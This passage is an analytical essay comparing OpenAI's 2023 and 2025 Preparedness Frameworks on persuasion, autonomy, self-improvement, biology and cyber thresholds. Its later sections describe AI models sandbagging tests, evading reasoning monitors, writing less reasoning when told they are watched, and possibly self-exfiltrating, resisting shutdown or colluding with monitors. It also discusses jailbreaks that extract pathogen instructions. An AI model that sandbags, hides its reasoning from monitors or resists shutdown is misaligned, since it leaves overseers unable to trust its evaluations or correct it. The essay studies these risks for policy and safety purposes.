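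Courtney Radsch, an AI ethics researcher with posts at Brookings and two other institutes, told Goldman and Kahn that the decision ignored context and that persuasion might be "existentially dangerous" to children, to people who know little about AI, or to those living under authoritarian governments. OpenAI can answer that the framework covers only harm on a mass scale and that it protects individual users by other means, such as its work on emotional well-being. That answer is reasonable for children and other vulnerable users, but it is less convincing for authoritarian states, where the harm could reach millions of people and the government itself may be doing the persuading.

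Oren Etzioni, who founded the non-profit TrueMedia to help people detect AI-made fakes, called it a mistake to downgrade deception while language models were becoming more persuasive. He wondered whether OpenAI was simply chasing revenue. There is little evidence of its motive. The persuasion category wasn't blocking a launch, although OpenAI might have wanted to remove it early if it expected trouble later.

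OpenAI can point out that the 2025 framework still covers some deception. The 2023 version placed tests for deception and social engineering under persuasion. Deception now appears under "Undermining Safeguards", a Research Category about models that trick their overseers or sabotage the controls on them. Social engineering appears under "Long-range Autonomy", as something a model might do during an attack that no human is directing. Both categories concern models acting on their own initiative. OpenAI now leaves people who use a model to deceive others to its usage rules, though they were a large part of what the 2023 version meant by social engineering. Etzioni's complaint therefore holds for the kind of deception he works on.

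Shyam Krishna of the research institute RAND Europe was more cautious. In his reading, OpenAI had stopped treating persuasion as a core risk and now treated it as a question for society, regulators or the company's ordinary rules. He said it was not yet clear how that would work out in politics.

An AI safety researcher outside OpenAI, who spoke anonymously because his employer hadn't authorised him to comment, found it reasonable for the company to handle malicious persuasion through its terms of service. He argued that such persuasion is hard to test for before release and more ambiguous than help with a weapon. As an example of the ambiguity, Goldman and Kahn cite researchers at Cornell and MIT who found that conversations with chatbots were effective at getting people to question conspiracy theories. A company that trained its model to be unpersuasive would also lose that benefit. But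 OpenAI still tracks cybersecurity, even though software that finds security flaws has good uses too.

### What experiments have found since

Much of this argument depended on how persuasive models are, and researchers soon had far better data on that than OpenAI's games could provide. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 76,977 people in the UK. Participants discussed one of 707 political issues with one of 19 models, and the researchers compared their opinions afterwards with those of a control group.

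The most persuasive set-up moved people by about 16 points on a 100-point scale. Extra training aimed at persuasion increased a model's effect by up to 51%, and a better prompt by up to 27%. Tailoring the argument to the individual and using a larger model mattered less. Conversation was more persuasive than a static written message, by 41% for GPT-4o and 52% for GPT-4.5. The models persuaded mainly by making many factual claims, and the methods that made them more persuasive also tended to make those claims less accurate.

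OpenAI's old persuasion tests mostly measured how single pieces of writing affected people, but conversation was more persuasive in these results. OpenAI had also never described any of the models in its tests as specially trained to persuade. Such training made one of the biggest differences, and a well-funded propagandist could do it with an openly available model.

In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (2025), Lin, Czarnek and colleagues had 2,306 people talk with a model that argued for one of the two main candidates before the 2024 American presidential election. The version that favoured Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale, and the version that favoured Donald Trump moved likely Harris voters about 1.5 points towards him. The researchers repeated the experiment before the 2025 elections in Canada, with 1,530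 people, and in Poland, with 2,118, and opposing voters moved around 10 points towards the model's candidate. The American effects may have been smaller because most voters already had firm opinions of both candidates.

In June 2026 Hackenburg and colleagues, from the UK government's AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford, released a preprint called *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*. They found that AI was more persuasive than champion debaters and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations.

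OpenAI had kept o1 at Medium because the model didn't outperform top human writers. It would be difficult to give the same reason for a system that beats champions and professionals at their own work, although debating differs from writing and other teams have yet to confirm the preprint's result. On the 2023 scale, such a system would fall between a good op-ed and a country-wide change agent. The scale didn't define that range, so OpenAI would have had to decide what High meant.

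None of this is evidence of severe harm as the framework defines it. The people in these experiments had agreed to take part and gave the model their attention, which is the hardest thing for a real campaign to get. They heard only one side, whereas in an election the other side can use the same tools. A shift of a few points on a scale doesn't necessarily change a vote, and some of the shift wears off. The donations are stronger evidence because people gave their own money, but giving when asked is far short of the Critical level, where a model makes people act against their own interest. No study has traced a path from a persuasive model to thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, and an ethics board would be unlikely to approve an experiment that set out to do so.

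The experiments weaken the argument that persuasion should be removed because it is hard to measure. Researchers can measure a model's persuasive effect on people in large samples with a control group, and can do so before release if the developer gives them access. OpenAI had done a version of this for GPT-4o. The experiments don't establish a link between that effect and catastrophe, so the difficulty of measurement is still a good reason not to set a precise threshold, but it is a poor reason not to test.

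### The return as "harmful manipulation"

When OpenAI dropped persuasion from its framework in April 2025, the European Union was drafting a code of practice to help developers of general-purpose AI comply with its AI Act. Goldman and Kahn reported that some Members of the European Parliament were unhappy with the latest draft, which no longer required companies to test for disinformation and threats to democracy, only to consider doing so. But the final code, published in July 2025, requires signatories with the most capable models to assess four risks: harmful manipulation, cyber offence, CBRN and loss of control.

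Two months later Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, added harmful manipulation to its own Frontier Safety Framework. It set a capability threshold for models that someone could misuse to change beliefs and behaviour systematically and substantially in high-stakes settings, in ways likely to cause severe harm. The wording is loose, and Google DeepMind has yet to show that it can measure this capability. Even so, a direct competitor of OpenAI had considered the same science and decided that a threshold was worthwhile.

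On 28 May 2026, OpenAI announced a second document to explain how it meets new legal requirements in California and the EU (OpenAI, 2026). It said the Preparedness Framework, which still left out persuasion, remained the foundation for managing the most serious risks.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers the same four risks as the European code. It defines harmful manipulation as the strategic distortion of human behaviour, and its examples include influence operations, election interference and campaigns to "undermine democratic processes". This solves the old problem of severity, at least on paper, because damage to a democracy now counts as a harm without first being converted into deaths or dollars.

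The document gives much less detail on what OpenAI will do about harmful manipulation. For cyber offence, CBRN and loss of control, OpenAI sets out three tiers of capability with examples, and says that it estimates how severe and how probable the harm is. Deception has moved again and now helps to define the tiers for loss of control. OpenAI sets no tiers for harmful manipulation. It calls its approach "exploratory" and says that measures such as monitoring after release may suit these risks better than testing a model beforehand.

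| | 2023 version: persuasion | Frontier Governance Framework: harmful manipulation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Levels | Four, from Low to Critical | None |
| Tests before release | The same evaluations with and without mitigations | None specified |
| Bar to release | A High score after mitigation | A general rule against releasing a model whose remaining risk is unacceptable |
| Bar to further development | A Critical score after mitigation | None specific to manipulation |
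| Use of monitoring | One source of evidence for the score | The preferred safeguard |

The general rule in the right-hand column sounds much like the old one. OpenAI won't deploy a model whose remaining risk is above acceptable levels unless it adds further safeguards. The tiers give readers some idea of when the other three risks become unacceptable, but OpenAI hasn't said what level of manipulation risk would be, so it is hard to see how the rule could stop a release on those grounds.

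Monitoring works against some of the threat. An operator who uses ChatGPT to write posts for hundreds of fake accounts leaves traces, and OpenAI's investigators have caught people doing this. It is less clear what they would look for if the model persuaded users in ordinary conversations, where the experiments found the larger effects. There might be no operator to ban, and in an election the evidence may arrive after people have voted.

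## Autonomy risks moved into research categories

OpenAI removed persuasion from the framework but kept most of the old "model autonomy" category in a new form. In the 2023 version, OpenAI said it tracked autonomy because an autonomous model would let people carry out misuse on a large scale and evade efforts to stop it. It also said a model would need autonomy to acquire resources, improve itself or "self-exfiltrate" (copy itself out of the company's computers).

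In 2025 OpenAI split its autonomy category into three. AI self-improvement remained a Tracked Category, while long-range autonomy and autonomous replication and adaptation became Research Categories. OpenAI also created Research Categories for sandbagging and undermining safeguards, which had no category of their own in 2023. A fifth Research Category covers nuclear and radiological risks.

| Research Category | What the model could do | OpenAI's "potential response" |
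| --- | --- | --- |
| Long-range autonomy | Carry out a long series of actions without human direction, enough to realise a High-level threat such as a cyberattack | Require a safeguards report on misalignment if the model is High or Critical in any Tracked Category |
| Autonomous replication and adaptation | Survive, copy itself, resist shutdown, gather resources and commit crimes that together cause severe harm, without using any tracked capability | Make this a Tracked Category |
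| Sandbagging | Perform very differently in tests from how it performs in real use, so that the tests are no longer valid | Find a way of testing that overcomes it, or assume a cautious upper bound |
| Undermining safeguards | Work against its own controls, for example by deceiving people, colluding with a model that monitors it, or planting flaws in safety code | Require safeguards that withstand this if the model is High or Critical in any Tracked Category |
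| Nuclear and radiological | Help someone make a radiological threat, or develop or obtain a nuclear one undetected | Strengthen safeguards in consultation with the US government |

OpenAI defined sandbagging and undermining safeguards by a model's tendency to do them as well as its ability, since a model that could deceive its testers might never do so. Both behaviours are dangerous indirectly, because they would hide or release other dangers. For example, a model might conceal its skill at biology during a test. That is a sensible reason to study them, but they may never qualify as Tracked Categories, because the criteria require a path from the capability itself to severe harm.

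The definition of autonomous replication is very demanding. A model meets it only if its spreading and lawbreaking together cause severe harm without relying on any tracked capability. A model that spread by hacking into servers would fall under the cybersecurity category instead. OpenAI could respond by moving replication to a Tracked Category. If it waited until a model met the definition, it would be writing the thresholds after mass harm had become possible.

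OpenAI also made nuclear risk a research category, though it has little to do with autonomy. OpenAI argued that the basics of weapon design are public, but the expertise needed to build a working weapon is extensive and classified. A builder would also need fissile material and specialised equipment, which are hard to get. OpenAI therefore couldn't study the whole problem alone, and it planned to ask US national security officials how best to assess it. In the meantime, it would train its models to refuse high-risk questions about building weapons, and test those refusals. Mowshowitz objected to most of the other demotions but accepted this one because he considers biology by far the biggest of the four CBRN threats.

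### Lighter duties

For each Research Category, OpenAI promises to work out how the harm could happen, develop better tests, and share summaries of its findings where feasible. It also reviews the research periodically and sends the results to the Safety Advisory Group, which can recommend changes to the framework. But OpenAI doesn't have to test each new model for these abilities or act on any test result. Stein-Perlman noticed that the promise to publish evaluations covers only the Tracked Categories, so outsiders might never learn how a model performed in the Research Categories.

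Suppose a model can rent servers, pay for them by doing online work, and keep copies of itself running with hardly any instruction, but is poor at hacking and mediocre at AI research. Under the 2023 version, OpenAI would have rated it Critical for autonomy and could not have developed it further until mitigations lowered the score. Under the 2025 version, it would not reach any threshold.

OpenAI argued that its threat models for long-range autonomy and replication (its accounts of how they would lead to harm) were too immature for the scrutiny that a Tracked Category receives. It also pointed out that it measured self-improvement with different tests. That is a good reason to separate the risks, but it doesn't explain why long-range autonomy and replication should carry lighter requirements. The argument about threat models is stronger. OpenAI could already test for self-replication in 2024,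 when GPT-4o failed all 100 trials. But even if the model had passed, OpenAI would not have known how many people were in danger, because the danger from a model that copies itself onto rented servers depends mainly on what it might do next.

Mowshowitz agreed that the risks were distinct but thought it was "very clearly not true" that they were too immature to track. He wrote that autonomy was emerging rapidly and cited a new report on the RepliBench benchmark as evidence that models were close to replicating themselves. OpenAI could have partly met this objection by keeping a threshold based only on the ability, as it had in 2023, and leaving its response undecided.

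### Two sets of thresholds for self-improvement

For self-improvement, OpenAI kept the High and Critical levels but redefined them.

| Level | 2023 version: model autonomy | 2025 version: AI self-improvement |
| --- | --- | --- |
| High | The model can do new, open-ended machine-learning tasks in a production codebase that would be a significant step towards self-improvement | The model has the same impact as giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career research engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024 |
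| Critical | The model can survive and copy itself at a profit with minimal instruction; or self-exfiltrate past current security; or do AI research fully autonomously, for example by finding and validating a twofold gain in compute efficiency | The model can fully automate AI research, shown by a superhuman research-scientist agent or by a generational improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months |

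A twofold gain in compute efficiency means getting the same result from half the computation. OpenAI's example of a generational improvement is the step from o1 to o3. A Critical model would help complete a step of that size in about four weeks instead of twenty.

The new Critical threshold is harder to reach. The old example required a single discovery, whereas the new measure requires a fivefold increase in pace, sustained for months. The alternative, a superhuman research scientist, is also more demanding than the old wording. A model that did an ordinary researcher's work unsupervised, and no faster, could have counted as Critical in 2023 but wouldn't in 2025. Mowshowitz considered even the old conditions "five alarm fires". He calculated that a developer who waited several months to confirm the faster pace would have built at least three more generations of models, and probably four.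 However, OpenAI calls the pace a "lagging indicator", and the research-scientist test is supposed to be triggered earlier.

The old example was flawed because the 2023 version didn't say whether the gain could be on a small model or had to hold for OpenAI's largest training runs. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a later test, called NanoGPT, that helps show the problem. An AI agent with a single processor tries to train a small language model to a set standard as quickly as possible. Its score is the fraction of the original training time that it saves, so a twofold gain would score 50%. The best human solution scores 72%, which makes training about 3.6 times faster. If a gain on such a small model had counted in 2023, an agent could have reached Critical just by speeding up that model's training. If the gain had to hold for OpenAI's largest training runs, the threshold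 would have been far higher.

The High thresholds are harder to compare, because the definition changed from a task to an effect on a whole workforce. A model might have met the 2023 definition with one impressive piece of work, but to meet the 2025 definition it must be useful to every researcher. However, Mowshowitz observed that a model can have as much impact as an assistant without being able to do the assistant's job, since small savings on many tasks add up.

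Opinions differed on whether the new level was too high. Stein-Perlman thought it was not, because models below it don't worry him in this category. Mowshowitz questioned the 2024 baseline. His *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework* had already called the 2023 High level for autonomy too high. He estimated that with a 2021 baseline, models in April 2025 were already very close to the new threshold. OpenAI uses 2021 as the baseline for biology and didn't explain the difference.

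The consequences of a High rating changed more than its definition. Under the 2023 version, OpenAI could not release a model that was still High in autonomy after mitigation. The 2025 version lists only one safeguard for High self-improvement, security controls against theft of the model. OpenAI treats High as an early warning that self-improvement may be starting to speed up, and by then it should have made significant progress on the safety and security work needed at Critical. Mowshowitz concluded that OpenAI would be willing to sell access to anything short of a superhuman AI researcher, though he doubted that any company would want its competitors to have such a model.

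### Which risks trigger protection against the model itself

Stein-Perlman's main objection concerns misalignment. Only the cybersecurity row of OpenAI's table clearly requires safeguards against a misaligned model, for large-scale internal use of a model rated High. OpenAI reasons that a model that can hack and act on its own over long periods could escape the systems that confine and monitor it, and that OpenAI could then lose its ability to track every other risk.

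The same reasoning seems to apply to a model that does AI research. It would work inside the company on its successors' code and training, where it would have opportunities to plant flaws. Stein-Perlman tentatively wished that internal use of a model with High self-improvement capability would trigger the same safeguards. Mowshowitz found it odd that OpenAI's appendix describes misalignment as a danger in several categories when the table requires protection in only one.

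The long-range autonomy category could close the gap. Its potential response is to require a misalignment report for any model rated High in a Tracked Category, which would include self-improvement. Stein-Perlman thought this was too unclear to rely on, because the response is optional and OpenAI doesn't say when it will measure long-range autonomy. He also couldn't tell whether a High cyber rating was enough to trigger the response or the model had to show long-range autonomy too. That question is relevant to the later dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model.

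In OpenAI's defence, the 2025 version says far more about misalignment than the 2023 version did. The old text's single sentence applied only to Critical models and didn't explain how anyone could obtain the evidence it demanded. The new appendix lists five claims that OpenAI might use to show that a model is safe:

- it lacks the ability to carry out harmful tasks on its own;
- it holds to human values even in unfamiliar situations;
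- it understands and follows instructions that rule out severe harm;
- people and other AI systems monitor it well enough to stop harmful actions;
- it lacks the access or permissions it would need to do harm.

OpenAI also suggests tests for each claim, such as having testers train a hostile agent to see whether the monitors catch it. Stein-Perlman distrusted the claims about values and instructions because OpenAI would support them largely by observing how models behave in tests and in past use, and a scheming model could misbehave too rarely to do so during a test.

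The new text improves protection against a model that is good at hacking, because OpenAI must guard against misalignment from the High level, including when the model is used inside the company. It offers much less protection against a model that is good only at AI research. Such a model may be unlikely, since hacking and AI research both depend heavily on programming. GPT-6 Astra reached Critical in cybersecurity while still below High in self-improvement, and OpenAI wrote that its cyber capabilities and "ability to act autonomously" meant the framework required safeguards even for internal use. However, the framework does not guarantee that other models will reach the cybersecurity threshold first.

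### OpenAI's ruling on Astra and the "research intern"

OpenAI released Astra on 3 September 2026. Its capability assessment had three parts, one for each of the 2025 Tracked Categories, so OpenAI had not promoted any Research Category by then. OpenAI also had not rated Astra High in self-improvement. Astra did better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, at debugging research and speeding up small training runs, so an earlier model is unlikely to have received that rating.

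OpenAI based the ruling on five tests, having retired one older test because models had nearly maxed it out and another because some of its problems were unsolvable under test conditions. In the most realistic one, models looked for 41 real bugs in OpenAI's own research experiments, which had taken experienced researchers hours or days to fix. Astra scored 78%, below the level that OpenAI treats as a sign of High capability. In the other four tests, models had to:

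- write fast low-level code for OpenAI's own chips;
- speed up the training of a small model, in the NanoGPT test;
- improve an existing open-source model within five hours, choosing the data and the training method themselves;
- compete on 72 machine-learning problems taken mostly from public competitions.

Three days later, in *Research acceleration* (2026), OpenAI announced that by its own measurements it had built an "automated research intern", meaning a system that can complete well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher days. It next aims to build an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Fortune (2026) describes this as a system that could set its own research questions and run experiments with less human supervision. Such a system might well have met the old Critical definition, but it would have to be superhuman, or speed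 up progress fivefold, to meet the new one.

The intern announcement appears at first to conflict with the ruling on Astra. By mid-August, OpenAI's research organisation was running agents for 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human work. The median researcher, ranked by agent use, was using more than $600 of computation a day on agents. Attendance fell at the office hours that teams held to help colleagues fix experiments, and one team stopped holding them. OpenAI wrote that its findings fitted a broad internal impression that agents were "meaningfully accelerating research progress".

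But an hour of agent work isn't equivalent to an hour of an engineer's work. Agents needed at least one human intervention in over half of the tasks they completed successfully that would take a person four to eight hours, and they did very little high-level planning. Researchers ran more experiments than before, but they also had much more computing power. OpenAI warned that the pace of research would probably not increase as much as these figures. An intern is also less capable than a mid-career engineer, so the ruling is defensible.

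How OpenAI checked Astra against the threshold is less clear. The definition concerns a model's effect on every researcher at the company, but the five tests measure whether it can do particular tasks alone. The usage figures are closer to the definition, but *Research acceleration* doesn't mention the self-improvement levels. Outsiders therefore can't tell how close to High the company thinks Astra is, or whether it counted the usage data.

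OpenAI had little to gain under its own rules from keeping Astra's self-improvement rating below High. Astra already needed High-standard security because of its biology and cybersecurity ratings, and a High self-improvement rating would have added no other listed safeguard. The rating would have mattered much more under the 2023 version, when a High score after mitigation would have stopped the release. Astra might have come closer to High under that version's definition, although it required open-ended work and OpenAI describes its intern's tasks as well defined.

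### How far OpenAI measured the Research Categories

OpenAI measured some of the Research Category abilities in Astra, but under other headings and without assigning levels. Its cybersecurity tests covered something close to long-range autonomy. Experts told Astra to break into a widely used browser, then gave it no ideas and supervised only for safety and validation. Astra developed a working attack in 29 hours, though on a build that lacked some of the usual protections. It adapted the attack to the official release after another 12 hours.

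In its sandbagging tests, OpenAI instructed Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol to do badly on a multiple-choice test of dangerous knowledge. Both complied, and their accuracy fell from 84.8% to 68.9%. OpenAI then used another model to monitor their chains of thought, the reasoning that models write out before they answer, for signs of sandbagging. When OpenAI also told the models to avoid detection, the monitor caught nearly every case with Sol but fewer than 11% with Astra. On a programming test, it caught none of Astra's sandbagging. OpenAI concluded that it probably could not catch covert sandbagging reliably.

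The possibility that a model deliberately underperforms on tests weakens any ruling that it is below a threshold, including the one on self-improvement. The framework suggests assuming a cautious upper bound on the model's ability, and OpenAI did so for some biology questions by counting every refusal as a correct answer. That works for refusals because testers can see them, but testers can't easily distinguish a deliberate mistake from an honest one.

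These experiments show what Astra can do when told to, not what it tends to do. When OpenAI asked Astra to sandbag and mentioned the monitor, but didn't ask it to hide the sandbagging, Astra didn't try to hide it. OpenAI also reported that Astra was less likely than Sol to violate safety restrictions overall.

A test related to undermining safeguards was less reassuring. OpenAI told Astra to attack a decoy system, and in some runs also told it that a monitor was reading its reasoning. In those runs Astra wrote much less reasoning, although it had not been instructed to hide, and the monitor caught fewer of its attacks. In some successful attacks it wrote no reasoning. A second monitor that could also see Astra's actions caught every attack, which supports monitoring a model's actions as well as its reasoning.

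OpenAI has since given this problem more weight than the 2025 framework did. Constantin's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company's additional monitoring required about 20% extra computation in August. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published in November, says the company now evaluates how reliably monitors can detect unsafe behaviour, both during training and before deployment. Later that month, in *People must remain in control of the future*, OpenAI proposed that developers agree on capability thresholds. To go beyond the first threshold, a developer would mainly have to show that it could still monitor its models.

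## What the High and Critical levels require

OpenAI kept biology and cybersecurity as tracked risks in 2025, so the dispute over them is about where the thresholds lie and what OpenAI must do when a model crosses one. OpenAI reworded the thresholds in both categories. Some changes make a level easier to trigger, so OpenAI's duties begin earlier, and others make it harder.

### The biological thresholds

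| Condition | 2023 version | 2025 version | Effect on the level |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| High: help for novices | Someone with basic training, such as an introductory biology course, can create a CBRN threat | Someone with a basic technical background can create a known biological or chemical threat | Slightly harder to trigger |
| High: point of comparison | None stated | The tools available in 2021 | Easier, increasingly so over time |
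| High: help for experts | An expert can develop a new threat, even a weak one | Removed | Harder |
| Critical: help for experts | An expert can develop a highly dangerous new threat | The same | No change |
| Critical: help for everyone | Anyone at all can create a known threat | Removed | Harder |
| Critical: no human needed | With laboratory equipment, the model can make a regulated or new CBRN threat by itself | The same, for biological threats only | Slightly harder |

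The 2021 comparison probably matters most in practice. OpenAI now has to compare a novice who uses the model with one who has unlimited access to the tools of 2021. Without a fixed date, a company could compare each model with the one before, find a small improvement every time and never declare High, even if the total help became very large. In 2023 OpenAI required only "meaningfully improved" help, and its sample tests compared people using a search engine with people who also had GPT.

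OpenAI lost an early warning when it removed the condition about helping experts with weak new threats. In 2023 it had called such threats a leading indicator of catastrophic ones, against which vaccines and other defences would be much weaker. A model that helps experts in this way might also help novices and so reach High, but the definition doesn't guarantee this.

The removal from Critical is more serious. Under the 2023 framework, a model that could guide anyone through making a known pathogen would have been Critical, and OpenAI would have had to stop developing it until mitigations lowered the score. Under the 2025 framework, the same model is High, so OpenAI may continue developing it under tighter security and release it with safeguards. OpenAI left this change out of its list of key changes. The change follows from the new definition of Critical, which requires a new kind of route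 to severe harm, because a known pathogen is an existing route. But the danger also depends on how many people could carry out an attack, and far more people have no biology training than have some.

Mowshowitz called the biological thresholds stronger. He was right about the 2021 comparison, which affects High, the level OpenAI's models were about to reach. At Critical, however, two conditions became harder to meet and none became easier.

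Neither version specifies how many novices the model has to help. Stein-Perlman pointed out that the High definition could mean enabling 0.01% of them (one in 10,000) or all of them.

### The cyber thresholds

An exploit is a working method of using a software flaw to break in. A zero-day exploit uses a flaw that the software's makers don't yet know about, and a hardened target is one with strong defences.

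| Condition | 2023 version | 2025 version | Effect on the level |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| High: finding flaws | The model alone can produce prototypes of high-value exploits against hardened targets | The model automates finding and exploiting "operationally relevant" flaws | Easier as to the target, harder in that a prototype may not be enough |
| High: running an attack | The model can carry out a whole operation from a detailed strategy | The model automates whole operations against "reasonably hardened" targets | Easier as to the target, unclear as to how much guidance it may have |
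| High: general condition | None | The model removes a bottleneck that limits the scale of attacks | Harder |
| Critical: finding flaws | Zero-day exploits of all severity levels "across all software projects" | The same exploits in "many hardened real-world critical systems" | Easier |
| Critical: planning an attack | The model can devise and carry out a new strategy against hardened targets from a broad goal | The same | No change |

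In 2023, OpenAI defined the High level by the rarest exploits, such as one that takes over an iPhone without its owner tapping anything. It deliberately excluded weaker flaws that attackers could already buy cheaply. Under the 2025 wording, a more ordinary flaw can count if it is useful in a real operation.

Under the old wording, it was almost impossible for a model to reach Critical by finding flaws, because a single program it couldn't exploit would have kept it below the level. Nobody could have tested it on all software either. The new wording requires only "many" systems, so OpenAI can test a sample and draw a conclusion. OpenAI's explanation of the risk still refers to exploits "for all software". The new wording later made a practical difference, because OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) justifies the Critical rating by the model's ability to exploit unknown flaws across many well-protected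 systems.

Mowshowitz considered the cyber thresholds "essentially unchanged". That description is fair for High, where some changes raise the threshold and others lower it, but it understates the change to Critical. He also remained worried about how quickly a model might go from High to Critical.

Stein-Perlman had a different worry about High, which he read as requiring automation. He thought AI might make human hackers far more effective before it could replace them. OpenAI's definition refers to removing bottlenecks "including by" automation, so OpenAI could read it to cover a model that made a small team of hackers as productive as a large one.

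### The loss of Low and Medium

On the 2023 scale, a model was rated Medium in cybersecurity if it more than halved the time an attacker needed for key tasks. Since 2025, OpenAI has had no level for that kind of boost unless it amounts to High.

Mowshowitz conceded that Low and Medium had little function, because everybody agreed that OpenAI could release Medium models and any decent model would by then be at least Medium. He still missed the four-level scale because it helped outsiders think about how dangerous a model was. In 2023 he had used it, with 1 as Low and 4 as Critical, to estimate GPT-4 Turbo at 2.1 for cybersecurity and 1.5 for persuasion, and had asked whether OpenAI agreed.

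The change loses a little information. The Medium label had stopped distinguishing OpenAI's models, and the company's written warning about biology in February 2025 was much more useful. But OpenAI chose to write that warning, whereas under the old scale it had to publish something about every category. At least one rival, Google DeepMind (2025), has since added levels, introducing "Tracked Capability Levels" in certain domains in an April 2026 addition to its framework announcement.

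### One model under both versions

In a hypothetical case, OpenAI wants to sell access to a new model. In a trial, biology undergraduates use it to write workable instructions for making a known pathogen, which they couldn't do with a search engine or any other tool from 2021. The model counts as High under both versions of the framework.

| Step | 2023 version | 2025 version |
| --- | --- | --- |
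| Measure the danger | Test copies without mitigations, including one fine-tuned for this misuse | Test a version that rarely refuses |
| Guard against theft | Harden security by the time the model reaches High | Apply the security controls listed for High |
| Add protections | Use whatever lowers the score, such as refusals or a release to trusted users only | Match safeguards to each plausible route to an attack |
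| Check the protections | Repeat the capability tests on the protected model | Measure each safeguard against a pass mark of its own |
| Apply the release rule | Release at Medium or below | Release if the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk |
| Decide | Leadership, with advice from the SAG | The same |

Suppose the protected model refuses every plain request from the students, but an expert tester gets full instructions out of it after 30 hours of trying.

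Under the 2023 version, the result depends on how OpenAI runs the second round of tests. If it only repeats the student trial, the model scores Medium or lower and OpenAI may release it. If it looks for the "worst known case", as it promised, it counts the tester's success and the model stays High. OpenAI then can't release it without stronger protections or a narrower group of users. Software that watches for suspicious users would not obviously help, because banning a user doesn't change what the model can do, which is what a capability test measures.

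Under the 2025 version, OpenAI compares the 30 hours with the threshold it set for jailbreak resistance. It can also ask whether its monitors would have noticed the tester and closed the account on the first day. If OpenAI believes they would have, the SAG can recommend release, even though the tester has shown that the model still has the dangerous knowledge and that a determined person can extract it.

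The new rule can therefore be stricter than a careless application of the old one, or more permissive than a careful application.

Goldman and Kahn reported that OpenAI would now consider releasing "high risk" models if it had taken steps to reduce the danger, whereas it had previously said it would release nothing above "medium risk". This comparison mixes two measurements, because the old limit applied to the score after mitigation, while "high risk" in the new version describes a model's capability before accounting for safeguards. A model with High capability could qualify for release under either version.

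In 2023 OpenAI included a scenario of this kind, in which its Preparedness team rates a newly trained model High in persuasion, OpenAI adds mitigations that lower the score to Medium, an outside auditor confirms the result, and OpenAI approves the release. The confusion may go back to the first reports. Axios' *OpenAI touts ‘scientific approach’ to measure catastrophic risk* (2023) explained that every model would get scores before and after mitigation, but gave the release rule without saying which score the rule applied to.

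The press version was a more accurate account of OpenAI's record, because none of the five models described earlier had needed mitigations to qualify for release.

Mowshowitz found a subtler difference. OpenAI didn't explain in 2023 how it would get a High model down to Medium, so readers could hope it would decide it had to remove the dangerous ability. In 2025 OpenAI wrote that reducing risk "generally does not require reducing capability". It still lists filtering the training data and making a model "unlearn" dangerous facts as possible safeguards, but only as options alongside refusals, monitoring and identity checks. Mowshowitz doubted that such safeguards could bring the risk down to Medium unless the model had barely crossed the High threshold. He expected them to make misuse a lot harder and delay it, but to fail if the public had access for long enough.

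### How sure OpenAI has to be

The SAG bases its judgement on the model's capability, the harms that could follow, the evidence on the safeguards and the risk that other companies' models already pose. For misuse by a person, OpenAI says it can meet the standard by supporting one or more of these claims for every plausible route to severe harm:

- **Robustness:** users can't get the dangerous help out of the model. OpenAI might record how much effort testers need to break it, or pay the public to find jailbreaks.
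- **Usage monitoring:** people or software stop a misuser before the harm reaches an unacceptable scale. OpenAI might measure what share of harmful requests the monitors catch, and how quickly it fixes a known jailbreak.
- **Trust-based access:** the people who can use the model won't cause severe harm with it. OpenAI might check identities, limit how much each customer can do and widen access in stages.

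In its announcement, OpenAI presented this as "stronger requirements" for what it means to sufficiently minimise a risk. The 2023 version had nothing comparable on what kinds of evidence would count. But the new version doesn't specify how much evidence is enough. It sets no minimum for testing effort, for example, so either ten hours or a thousand would be acceptable.

OpenAI has a reasonable case against a single figure. It measures resistance to jailbreaks in hours of effort, monitoring in percentages, and its response to a new jailbreak in days or minutes, and these have no common scale. A product for screened laboratories also needs different protection from one that anybody can open in a browser. Assessing each safeguard separately lets OpenAI find and repair a weak one, which it could not have identified from a rating that fell from High to Medium.

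Separate pass marks for each safeguard don't establish an overall level of safety, though. Suppose refusals stop 95% of dangerous requests and a monitor blocks 90% of the remainder. If the two fail independently, only 0.5% of requests get through, but someone who tried 200 times would have about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. That chance would be higher if the same trick worked against both safeguards, and lower if users were banned after a few failures and couldn't easily open new accounts.

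Stein-Perlman, who objected that no level of assurance is specified, also criticised one of the suggested measurements, which is how rarely people had jailbroken OpenAI's earlier products. He thought this was weak evidence that a new model could withstand repeated attacks by a sophisticated team. If one such team could cause a catastrophe, a low average rate of jailbreaks does not show that the model is safe.

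His proposals on security suggest a way to meet the objection without setting a universal number. He wanted OpenAI to say which attackers it planned to withstand and to state, for example, that competent testers had tried a particular attack and failed. It could do the same for misuse by promising, for instance, that a trained biologist with an ordinary account and 100 hours would not get a usable protocol. Outsiders could then argue about whether 100 hours was enough and hire people to test the claim.

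OpenAI is therefore right about the method, but the objection to the missing standard still holds. The framework requires OpenAI to choose a pass mark for every safeguard, so numbers should exist inside the company, but OpenAI doesn't have to publish them. In September 2026 OpenAI used the same phrase, "sufficiently minimize", to clear Astra for release, although the potential harm at Critical is much greater than at High.

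### Tests on fine-tuned copies

Adler complained that OpenAI no longer had to test fine-tuned versions of its models. This is true of most releases, but not all.

OpenAI's 2023 promise to test such copies did not depend on who would have access to the model. The 2023 post *OpenAI Preparedness Framework* interpreted the plan even more broadly, as testing fine-tuned models both before and after OpenAI added its mitigations.

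In 2025 OpenAI promised to test a version of the model that almost never refuses on safety grounds, using its most capable settings and the best scaffolding available. It also promised to adapt the tests to the access it expected users to have, "e.g. doing finetuning if the weights will be released". Letting customers fine-tune an existing model can also count as a new release under the framework, if the change means the old reports no longer reasonably apply.

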